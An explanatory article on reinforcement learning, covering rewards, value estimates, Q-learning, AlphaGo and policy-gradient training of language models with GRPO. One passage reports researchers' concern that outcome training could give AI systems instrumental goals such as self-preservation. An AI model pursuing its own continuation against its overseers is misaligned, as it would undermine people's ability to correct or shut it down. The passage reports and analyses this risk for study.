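# Reinforcement learning from outcomes: how AI systems adjust their strategies and whether this makes them pursue goals

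## How does learning from outcomes differ from being told what to do?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward measures how well things turned out, and the training procedure makes better-scoring behaviour more likely. The name comes from animal psychology, where reinforcement means an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, by Barto and Dietterich, traces the principle to Edward Thorndike's "law of effect" of 1911. The method's early successes included a backgammon program by Gerry Tesauro that learned this way in the 1990s and eventually outplayed the best humans, according to the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Developers now also apply the method to large language models, the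 systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

A trainer who wants a model to write a short program that sorts a list of dates can show it a programmer's solution and adjust the model until it gives that solution, or something close to it, a high probability. Alternatively, the trainer can have the model write a program, then run six automated tests on it and record 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fails. The trainer repeats this many times, making the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less so. With this second method, the model is trained on a correct program only if it writes one itself.

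Sutton and Barto call the programmer's solution instructive feedback and the test score evaluative feedback. They consider the use of evaluative feedback the most important feature distinguishing reinforcement learning. Instructive feedback gives the correct action regardless of what the learner did, so the programmer's solution is the same whether the model's own attempt was nearly right or hopeless. Evaluative feedback depends entirely on what the learner did. It measures how good that attempt was, but not whether another would have been better. A score of 0 doesn't identify the faulty line, and even when the score is 1, a simpler program might exist or the six tests might have missed a mistake.

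Barto and Dietterich compare learning from outcomes to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. Each reading shows how good the present spot is, but not which way to walk. They also point out that anyone can turn a task with known right answers into a reinforcement learning task by treating a smaller error as a larger reward, though this makes the problem harder. The reverse is generally impossible. Supervised learning uses labelled right answers and tries to reproduce them on new cases, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, which may be something it hasn't tried yet. Reinforcement learning is therefore especially useful where people can judge a result but cannot easily produce one, as in Barto and Dietterich's examples of master-level chess and the control of a national power grid.

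### The agent and its environment

In the textbook description, an agent makes the choices, and the environment is everything outside the agent that it interacts with. Here, the word "agent" doesn't imply anything about intentions. Sutton and Barto use it instead of the engineers' term "controller" because more people understand it.

The agent interacts with its environment in a loop. At each step, it receives the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. For a robot in a maze, the state might be its position and the actions the directions it can move in. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems, it is usually a neural network. An episode is one self-contained run, such as a game of chess or a trip through the maze.

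Training tries to increase the return, which is the total reward from a given moment on, rather than just the next reward. Later rewards usually count for less. If $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, the discounted return is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters. Close to 1, distant rewards count almost in full.

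An exercise in the textbook shows what discounting does. A designer gives a maze robot +1 for getting out and 0 at every other step, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot isn't getting better at escaping. This is because every escape earns a return of 1, however long it takes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an escape on the tenth step is worth $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, at the start of the run, while an escape on the fiftieth is worth about 0.006, so the robot gets a higher return by escaping sooner. A reward of −1 for every step inside the maze would also favor faster escapes.

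Neither fix specifies the robot's route. Sutton and Barto insist that the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. But when only winning is rewarded, the reward may arrive forty moves after the move that decided the game. Most methods for handling this delay rely on estimates of value, the return that the agent can expect from a given state.

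### Exploration and exploitation

A score covers only the attempt that earned it, so a learner has to try an option to find out about it. Barto and Dietterich treat this as a point of logic. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop on seeing the name, but a learner looking for the better of two options has to try both, because "better" is a comparison. Every learner of this kind therefore faces a conflict between exploitation, which means choosing the option with the best record, and exploration, which means trying another to learn about it.

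Suppose the model has two methods of writing the date program. Method A passes the tests 50% of the time and method B 80% of the time, but the learner can use only a running average of each method's scores to choose between them. It tries each once. With a probability of one in ten (0.5 × 0.2), A passes and B fails, which puts the averages at 1 and 0. A learner that always exploits will then use A forever, because A's average will fall towards 0.5 but never reach 0, and B's will stay at 0 because B is never tried again. Over a thousand attempts, the learner will pass about 300 fewer times than if it had used B.

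Now suppose the learner picks between the methods at random on 10% of its attempts. In the next hundred attempts, B gets about five tries and passes about four of them. That raises B's average to about 0.67, more than enough to overtake A. From then on, the learner uses B 95% of the time and passes about 78.5% of its attempts, which is 1.5 points lower than if it stopped trying A.

Sutton and Barto ran a larger version of this comparison, on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten options each and a thousand choices per problem. The learner that always chose the option that looked best so far found the best option in only about a third of the problems. One that chose at random 10% of the time usually found it, but never picked it on more than 91% of its choices, since nine in ten of the random picks went to other options. How best to balance trying other options against using the best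 one found so far is still an open question in general, but it doesn't arise for a learner that is given the correct answer.

### How language models fit the scheme

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers people have written. Both stages use instructive feedback, because the text contains the "right" next token at every position. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and the model before that stage is called the base model.

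In the reinforcement learning stage the trainer samples complete attempts, or rollouts, from the model. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, spell out how this matches the agent's loop. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is simply the old one with that token added. The episode ends when the model produces a marker for the end of its answer, the reward is zero at every token before that, and there is no discounting. Training then looks for the weights $\theta$ (the numbers inside the network that determine its probabilities) that give the highest expected reward,

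$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response that the policy $\pi_\theta$ generates, and $R(x,y)$ the score for that response. Exploration comes largely for free. The model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so ten rollouts from one prompt will usually differ.

Learning from outcomes gives a model far less information per example than imitation does. A worked answer of 300 tokens shows the model the right token at every step, but the model's own attempt of the same length earns only one number, which applies to the good and bad parts alike.

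Zhang and colleagues instead treat ordinary training on single answers as one decision, with the whole response as the action. They reserve the many-step description for "agentic" training, in which the model calls tools, reads the results and acts again. When the reward depends only on the finished response, describing it as one decision or many doesn't change the quantity that training is meant to maximise. Agentic training adds new information from outside between one action and the next, such as a search result, an error message or a reply from a user.

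An outcome reward depends only on the final result of an attempt, while a process reward scores the intermediate steps. A verifier decides whether a result is correct, typically by comparing it with a known answer or running the code. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), for instance, the verifier returns 1 or 0 when the text ends. As *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, "outcome" refers to where the reward is applied, not who judges it, so the judge can also be another model.

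*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares outcome and process rewards on one task, in which a model must write out a path through a network of connected points. The outcome reward is 1 if the path reaches the target and every step follows a real connection, and 0 otherwise. The process reward is +1 for reaching the target and −1 for each step between unconnected points. A path that reaches the target with one such invalid step totals 0 under both schemes, but the process reward assigns the −1 to that step. This feedback is still evaluative, because it marks the step as wrong without identifying the right one.

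Current methods also differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns from people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and its score becomes the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a check, such as whether the code passed its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents.

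### Learning in the weights and adapting within a task

People who say a model "adjusts its strategy in response to feedback" may mean either of two different things. A coding agent might run the six tests, get an error message about 29 February, and rewrite the line that handles leap years. This changes its behaviour but not its weights. The error message became part of the state, and a fixed policy produces different actions in different states. Unless someone saves a record of the session, the next one starts without that information.

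Training changes the policy itself. After the episode ends, the trainer computes the reward and updates the model's weights. The update slightly changes the model's starting probabilities on every later task, including tasks that have nothing to do with dates. The reward doesn't have to appear in any text the model reads.

The two processes interact. If rollouts in which the model reruns the tests after each edit pass more often, training will make rerunning the tests more likely, and the finished model will recover from errors better even though its weights are frozen. In February 2026, Microsoft Research proposed a closer link with a method called Experiential Reinforcement Learning, in which an agent pauses to reflect on its mistakes. It observed that people rarely get better at working together from success or failure alone. A deployed agent that recovers from an error is using a policy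 that earlier training of either kind may have produced, and its recovery is not itself reinforcement learning.

### From instructions to goals

A worked answer shows a model both the desired result and how to reach it, while an outcome reward specifies only the result and leaves the model to find its own method. A larger claim about what such training does to AI systems is based on this difference.

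Zhang and colleagues present it as progress that reinforcement learning turns "passive sequence generators" into autonomous agents that plan, use tools and adapt. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe reinforcement learning as a standard way to train an AI on new tasks "through goal-seeking behavior", and they see danger in it. They expect goals such as self-preservation to emerge because these are useful for achieving almost any other goal. They think a model can also pick up human goals by imitation. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a problem like curing ageing seems to require an AI that is "dogged, strategic, and goal-oriented".

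The claim is that training on outcomes turns a system that executes instructions into one that pursues goals. People disagree about what would count as pursuing a goal, and the claim combines several ideas that could be true or false separately. A model might learn to switch methods when one fails. It might come to choose actions based on what it expects a grader to reward. It might acquire instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. Any of these changes might be limited to the tasks it trained on or extend well beyond them.

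## How is a delayed outcome traced back to earlier actions?

A chess program that receives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else gets only one score per game. In a forty-move win, the seventeenth move may have been brilliant, the twenty-third a blunder that the opponent overlooked, and most of the others irrelevant to the result, but the score is the same for all of them. In 1961, Marvin Minsky called the question of how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions that may have helped produce it the credit-assignment problem. Sutton and Barto regard every method in their textbook as, in a sense, an attempt to solve this problem.

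The simplest method is to give every move equal credit. In the early 1960s Donald Michie designed a noughts-and-crosses player called MENACE, made of matchboxes, one for each position in the game. Each box held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move, and the operator chose a move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a game, the operator added beads to the boxes used in it or took some away, depending on the result. A blunder in a winning game therefore became more likely, along with the good moves. Blunders turn up more often in lost games than in won ones, so this tends to correct itself, but only over many games.

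### Values

Value estimates let a learner judge the situations along the way instead. Formally, the value of a state $s$ is the expected return from there under a policy $\pi$:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $G_t$ is the return from that step, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over everything that might happen under the policy. For the chess program, without discounting, the value of a position is the program's probability of winning from there. The action value, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. Values depend on the policy, so a position that is nearly won for a grandmaster may have a much lower value for a beginner.

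Reward and value can differ. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent wanders at random over a five-by-five grid and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 but then moves the agent to the bottom edge, where more bumps are likely. Another gives a reward of only 5 but moves the agent to a better square. With a discount rate of 0.9, the first square has a value of 8.8, less than its reward, and the second has a value of 5.3, more than its reward.

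The return from one step is the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after, so the values of neighbouring states must fit together. The Bellman equation, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, states how:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\big]$$

The bracket holds the reward $r$ for one step plus the discount rate $\gamma$ times the value of the next state $s'$. The term $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to that next state and reward, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks $a$ in state $s$. The two sums use these probabilities to average the bracket over all possible actions, next states and rewards.

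Replacing the average over actions with the maximum gives the equation for the state values under the best possible policy. An agent that knew these values would only need to look one step ahead, because the value of the next state already accounts for the rewards expected after it. But finding them exactly is rarely feasible. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving the equation for it would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of 2018. Solving the equation also requires knowing $p$, which a learner usually doesn't know. So the learner has to estimate values from experience.

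### Waiting for the result or learning from the next estimate

One way to do this is to wait until the episode ends, work out the return that actually followed each state, and move the estimate $V$ for that state part of the way towards it. This is the Monte Carlo method:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,G_t - V(S_t)\,\big]$$

The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait. After a single step it compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. The gap is the temporal-difference error, $\delta_t$:

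$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t), \qquad V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a drive home from work. You leave the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. Twenty-five minutes later you are stuck in a traffic jam and think you need another 25. With the Monte Carlo method, you can't revise your original estimate until you get home and know the true time. Temporal-difference learning lets you start shifting it from 30 towards 50 while you are still in the jam. The drawback is that you are correcting one guess with another, which is called bootstrapping.

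A three-state example shows how an outcome changes the estimates for earlier states. Suppose A always leads to B, B to C, and C to the end of the episode. The last step gives a reward of 1 and the others give none. All estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

In the first episode, the steps from A to B and from B to C bring no reward and lead to states with estimates of 0. The error for each step is 0, so the estimates for A and B don't change. The step out of C produces an error of 1, and C's estimate rises by half of that, to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from B leads to a state with an estimate of 0.5, so B's target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its estimate moves halfway there, to 0.225. A's estimate stays at 0 because B's estimate was still 0 when the learner moved from A to B. In the third episode, A's estimate rises to half of 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.101.

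| Episodes completed | A, temporal difference | B, temporal difference | C, temporal difference | A, Monte Carlo | B, Monte Carlo | C, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.709 | 0.788 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 0.809 | 0.899 | 0.999 |
| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

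Monte Carlo does better here, by a wide margin in the early episodes. But nothing in this chain is random, so the learner can get the exact answer from a single return. Most tasks involve some randomness. Sutton and Barto also tested a row of five states in which the learner starts in the middle, moves left or right at random, and receives a reward of 1 only if it leaves on the right. Over 100 episodes, averaged across 100 runs, temporal-difference learning had consistently smaller errors than Monte Carlo.

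Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning can assign different values to a state from the same experience. Suppose a learner has seen eight short episodes. Seven started in state Y, and six of those ended with a reward of 1 and one with no reward. The eighth started in state X, moved to Y and ended with no reward. Monte Carlo learning estimates the value of X as 0, because the only episode that included X earned 0. Temporal-difference learning, run over the same eight episodes until its estimates settle, gives ¾, because X led to Y and six of the eight episodes that included Y ended with a reward of 1.

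In chess, X could be a new opening that led to a familiar strong position, from which the program lost through later mistakes. Temporal-difference learning still credits the opening for the position it reached. This is correct only if the state includes everything relevant to the future. If the opening had used most of the program's time and the state didn't include the time remaining, ¾ would be too high.

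According to Sutton and Barto, nobody has proved that either method is faster in general, but temporal-difference learning has usually been faster in practice on tasks with some randomness. It can also learn during very long episodes, or in tasks that never end.

### From values to actions

Knowing the value of every state isn't enough to pick an action unless the agent can also predict which state each action leads to. Action values avoid this, because the agent can just take the action with the highest number. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, learns them with a small change to the temporal-difference update:

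$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - Q(S_t, A_t)\,\big]$$

$Q(S_t, A_t)$ is the current estimate for taking action $A_t$ in state $S_t$. Because of the maximum, the update is calculated as if the learner will next take the action with the highest estimate, even when it is about to try a different one. This lets it learn about the best policy while following a more exploratory one. With a table of values and a suitably shrinking step size, the estimates converge to the optimal values as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

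Suppose A has an exit that gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Continuing to B gives no immediate reward but has a value of 0.81. An agent that compared only immediate rewards would always take the exit, while one that compared correct action values would continue. The main benefit of a learned value is that it lets the agent take a consequence three steps away into account when choosing its current action. The choice still depends on the discount rate. At $\gamma = 0.7$, continuing has a value of only 0.49, so taking the exit is correct.

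The estimates also have to become accurate first. If the learner already values the exit at nearly 0.5, it needs six full trips through B and C before its estimate for continuing is higher. If it picks at random 10% of the time, it will continue in only about 5% of episodes, so six trips will take around 120 episodes.

Learning about the best policy while following another can also reduce the reward collected during training. Sutton and Barto put a learner on a grid with a cliff along one side, where each step gave a reward of -1, a fall gave -100, and one choice in ten was random. Q-learning learned the values of the shortest route, which ran along the edge, and its random moves sometimes took it over. A variant called Sarsa, which uses the estimate for the action it actually takes next instead of the highest estimate, learned a longer path away from the cliff and collected more reward during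 training.

Actor–critic methods store the policy, called the actor, separately from the value estimate, called the critic. The actor has adjustable weights that set the probability of each action. The method trains the critic with the temporal-difference update. After each action, it computes the temporal-difference error and makes that action more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative.

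What matters for the actor is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than what the policy would achieve on average from the same state:

$$\text{Adv}_\pi(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)$$

Suppose the current policy takes the exit from A half of the time. The value of A is then the average of 0.5 for exiting and 0.81 for continuing, or 0.655. Subtracting this from the value of each action gives continuing an advantage of +0.155 and exiting an advantage of −0.155. Both actions lead to some reward, so a method that strengthened every rewarded action would strengthen both. A method that used advantages instead would make exiting less likely. If the critic is accurate, the temporal-difference error after an action equals that action's advantage on average.

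Subtracting such a baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it can greatly reduce the noise, so learning can be much faster. An actor–critic method also uses the critic's estimate of the next state's value in place of the actual return. This reduces the noise further, though errors in that estimate then affect the policy.

### Looking ahead before acting

Q-learning doesn't predict what an action will do. At A, the trained agent compares 0.81 with 0.5 and continues, and neither number contains any information about B, C or the end. Methods like this are called model-free, where a model is anything the agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to an action. A model-based method uses a model to plan. At A, a planner could generate the sequence A, B, C, end and add up the discounted rewards to get 0.81.

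The planner and the Q-learning agent make the same choices until something changes. If the reward at the end disappears, a planner whose model includes the change takes the exit the next time it is in A. The Q-learning agent first has to reach the end and receive no reward, and the lower value then spreads back to earlier steps as slowly as the higher value did. With the same step size and discount, and without exploration, it makes five unrewarded trips before its estimate for continuing falls below 0.5.

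Only an agent that plans at the moment of choice evaluates possible outcomes before acting, but a model-free agent can appear to do the same. Farsighted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system is considering the future. Sutton and Barto describe a noughts-and-crosses learner that would set up multi-move traps for a shortsighted opponent. It picks the next position with the highest learned value, without modelling the opponent or searching through future moves.

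Some systems use a model of their environment only to produce extra practice. In Sutton and Barto's Dyna-Q, the agent records what each action led to and replays these records as if they were new experience. They tested it in a maze of 47 squares with a reward only at the goal. Halfway through its second episode, the learner without replay had a useful policy only for the last square before the goal, and it needed about 25 episodes to get close to the best route. With five replayed steps for every real one, it needed about five episodes, and with fifty it needed three.

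An agent's model of its environment can also be wrong. In a later test, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, but the basic Dyna-Q agent never used it. Its model did not include the shortcut, so more planning made the agent less likely to explore and find it.

Planning at the moment of choice suits games well because the rules are a perfect model of the game. The hard part is knowing when to stop, since no program can follow every line of play to the end. At some point it must estimate who is winning instead. In Go, making this estimate was the main obstacle. Müller, a specialist, predicted in 2002 that nobody would ever find a simple and reasonable way to do it.

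DeepMind's AlphaGo, presented in 2016, used learned values instead. Its developers first trained a network to imitate human experts, using nearly 30 million of their moves. They then improved a copy of it with reinforcement learning, in which it played earlier versions of itself and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. The developers then trained a separate value network to predict the winner from a position, using 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. This was Monte Carlo learning because the target was the final result rather than the next estimate.

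During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In each round, the search followed the most promising branches to the edge of the tree and added a new position there, guided by the network that imitated human moves. It evaluated that position with the value network and by quickly playing the game out to the end. It then used the average of the two results to update every branch on the way back to the current position. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move that the search had visited most.

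Using its value network without playouts, AlphaGo was stronger than every other Go program of the time. The full version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and a similar version later won four of five games against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and no human games. It used the search during training as well as in play. For each position, the search produced better move probabilities than the network had, and training moved the network towards them, so the next search began with a better network. The same training taught the network to predict the winner.

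AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it went from random play to a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. The same training method worked for all three games, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that each game needed its own network, and that one trained for chess cannot play Go well.

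### Where value estimates fail

Temporal-difference learning can pass an outcome backward only after the learner has reached it. In a chain of twenty states with two actions in each, where every wrong choice ends the episode without reward, a learner that chooses at random will reach the end about once in a million attempts. Until then, every temporal-difference error is 0, so the learner has nothing to learn from.

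DQN, a DeepMind system that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network, learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. It reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the games it tried. But on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring, it did about as well as random play. Sutton and Barto attribute this to the game's need for deep planning, which DQN wasn't designed to do.

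Estimates can also be consistently too high. Q-learning uses the highest of several estimates, which is often one that is too high by chance. Sutton and Barto described a small task in which one action ended the episode with a reward of 0 and the other led to a state with many options, each with an average reward of −0.1 but a lot of random variation. Choosing the second action was always a mistake, yet Q-learning strongly preferred it at first because at least one option usually looked good by chance. Keeping two independent sets of estimates, one to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value, almost eliminated the problem.

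A table stores a separate number for each state, while a neural network shares its weights among all states, so correcting one estimate changes others. This sharing lets a program handle positions it has never seen before, but it can make the estimates unstable when combined with bootstrapping and training on experience from a different policy. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. In a standard example with seven states, every reward is 0, so the correct value of every state is 0, yet the weights grow without limit at any step size. Removing any one of the three ingredients avoids the instability, but each is useful enough that developers are reluctant to give it up.

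Long tasks compound these errors. If C's estimate is too high, B's will become too high, and then A's, and each update may add its own error. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) states that the accumulated error is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Its method adds up the actual rewards over $h$ steps before relying on an estimate, which changes the factor to $1/(1-\gamma^h)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, using ten steps reduces the factor from 100 to about 10.5.

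In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), DQN with one-step updates accumulated large errors in its value estimates on a long task and still performed poorly with every setting the researchers tried. They suspect a fundamental limit but allow that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might get around it. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps the one-step update and adds a penalty when estimates several steps apart violate an inequality that correct values would satisfy. This did better than both one-step and multi-step updates on a range of benchmarks, with a similar running time.

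However, longer stretches include more of the luck in a particular episode. Sutton and Barto find that an intermediate length typically works better than either extreme. Using a stretch that runs to the end of the episode is the Monte Carlo method again. It avoids errors from other estimates, but its single return combines the effects of everything that happened along the way.

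## How does one final score change a language model?

Most reinforcement learning on language models works at the Monte Carlo extreme. The model writes a whole answer, a checker scores it, and the trainer uses that score to adjust the weights, usually without estimating the value of intermediate steps. A calculation called the policy gradient turns the score into an adjustment.

### The policy gradient

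For a single prompt $x$, the expected reward is the score of every possible answer $y$, weighted by the probability that the model gives that answer:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ to raise this quantity fastest. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the score of any given answer, so only $\pi_\theta$ needs differentiating. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is

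$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

We can't compute the sum directly because there are far too many possible answers. But the expression on the right is an average over answers the model writes, so we can estimate it from a handful of samples.

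The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the gradient in this form, averaged over prompts as well:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The trainer raises the log-probability of every token in a sampled answer in proportion to the answer's score.

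The derivation never differentiates $R$, so the score can come from a non-differentiable source, such as a test suite that returns 1 or 0, as Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. Training uses only the number, so a compiler, a chess result or a person's verdict could also provide it.

The formula has a practical weakness, which is that it strengthens every answer with a positive score. If a good answer scores 11 and a poor one 10, it pushes both up. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score fixes this without changing the expected update, as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the answer sampled. The baseline's average contribution is

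$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

A baseline can greatly reduce noise. For example, suppose a model chooses between those two answers with equal probability, controlled by a single weight. Raising the weight makes the good answer more likely, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the good answer and −0.5 for the poor one. Without a baseline, a sample of the good answer changes the weight by 11 × 0.5 = +5.5 and a sample of the poor one changes it by 10 × −0.5 = −5. The average is the correct +0.25, but half of the samples move the weight far in the wrong direction. With a baseline of 10.5, the good answer gives 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 and the poor one gives −0.5 × −0.5 = +0.25, so every sample makes the correct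 change. With thousands of possible answers, a baseline doesn't remove all the noise, but it usually removes much of it.

A score minus a baseline is an estimate of the advantage. An actor–critic method would get the baseline from its critic.

### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without a critic. It gets the baseline from the model's other answers to the same prompt. The trainer samples a group of $G$ answers, has the checker score each one, and standardises the scores within the group. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, give the advantage of answer $i$ as

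$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}$ the group's mean and $\sigma_r$ the group's standard deviation.

If the model writes eight programs for the date-sorting prompt and two of them pass all six tests, the scores are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433$$

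Each passing program has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The trainer then applies +1.73 to every token of the two passing programs and −0.58 to every token of the six failing ones. The same calculation for other numbers of passes gives:

| Programs that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each passing program | Advantage of each failing program |
|---|---|---|
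| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A program gets a large boost if it is the only one to pass and a large penalty if it is the only one to fail. When all eight pass or all eight fail, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and this term doesn't change the weights, even though the trainer has used compute to generate eight programs. (The standard deviation is then 0 too, so trainers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

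How often this happens depends on how hard the prompt is. A model that passes 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups. At a pass rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have eight passes or eight failures. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete text. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it.

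### Limiting the size of the change

Generating answers takes a lot of computation, so trainers often take several update steps from one batch. After the first step, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, and the advantages become less accurate as the difference grows. To address this, GRPO uses a technique from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017.

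For each token, the trainer computes the ratio $\rho$ of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. It then maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. On the first step every ratio is 1, and the update is the ordinary policy gradient. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, take two steps from each batch of 128 answers and set the limits at 0.2 below and 0.28 above. With those settings, a token in a passing program that began with a probability of 0.30 stops receiving a push once it reaches 0.384. In a failing program it stops at 0.24.

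Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided. If other updates have moved a token's probability the wrong way, the correction still applies in full. The limit is also soft, because all tokens share the same weights and an update meant for one token can push another past its limit.

Clipping compares the model with its own recent past, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty restrains the total. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the model's own answers, of the log of how much more likely each answer has become than under a fixed reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The trainer subtracts a multiple of it from the reward:

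$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

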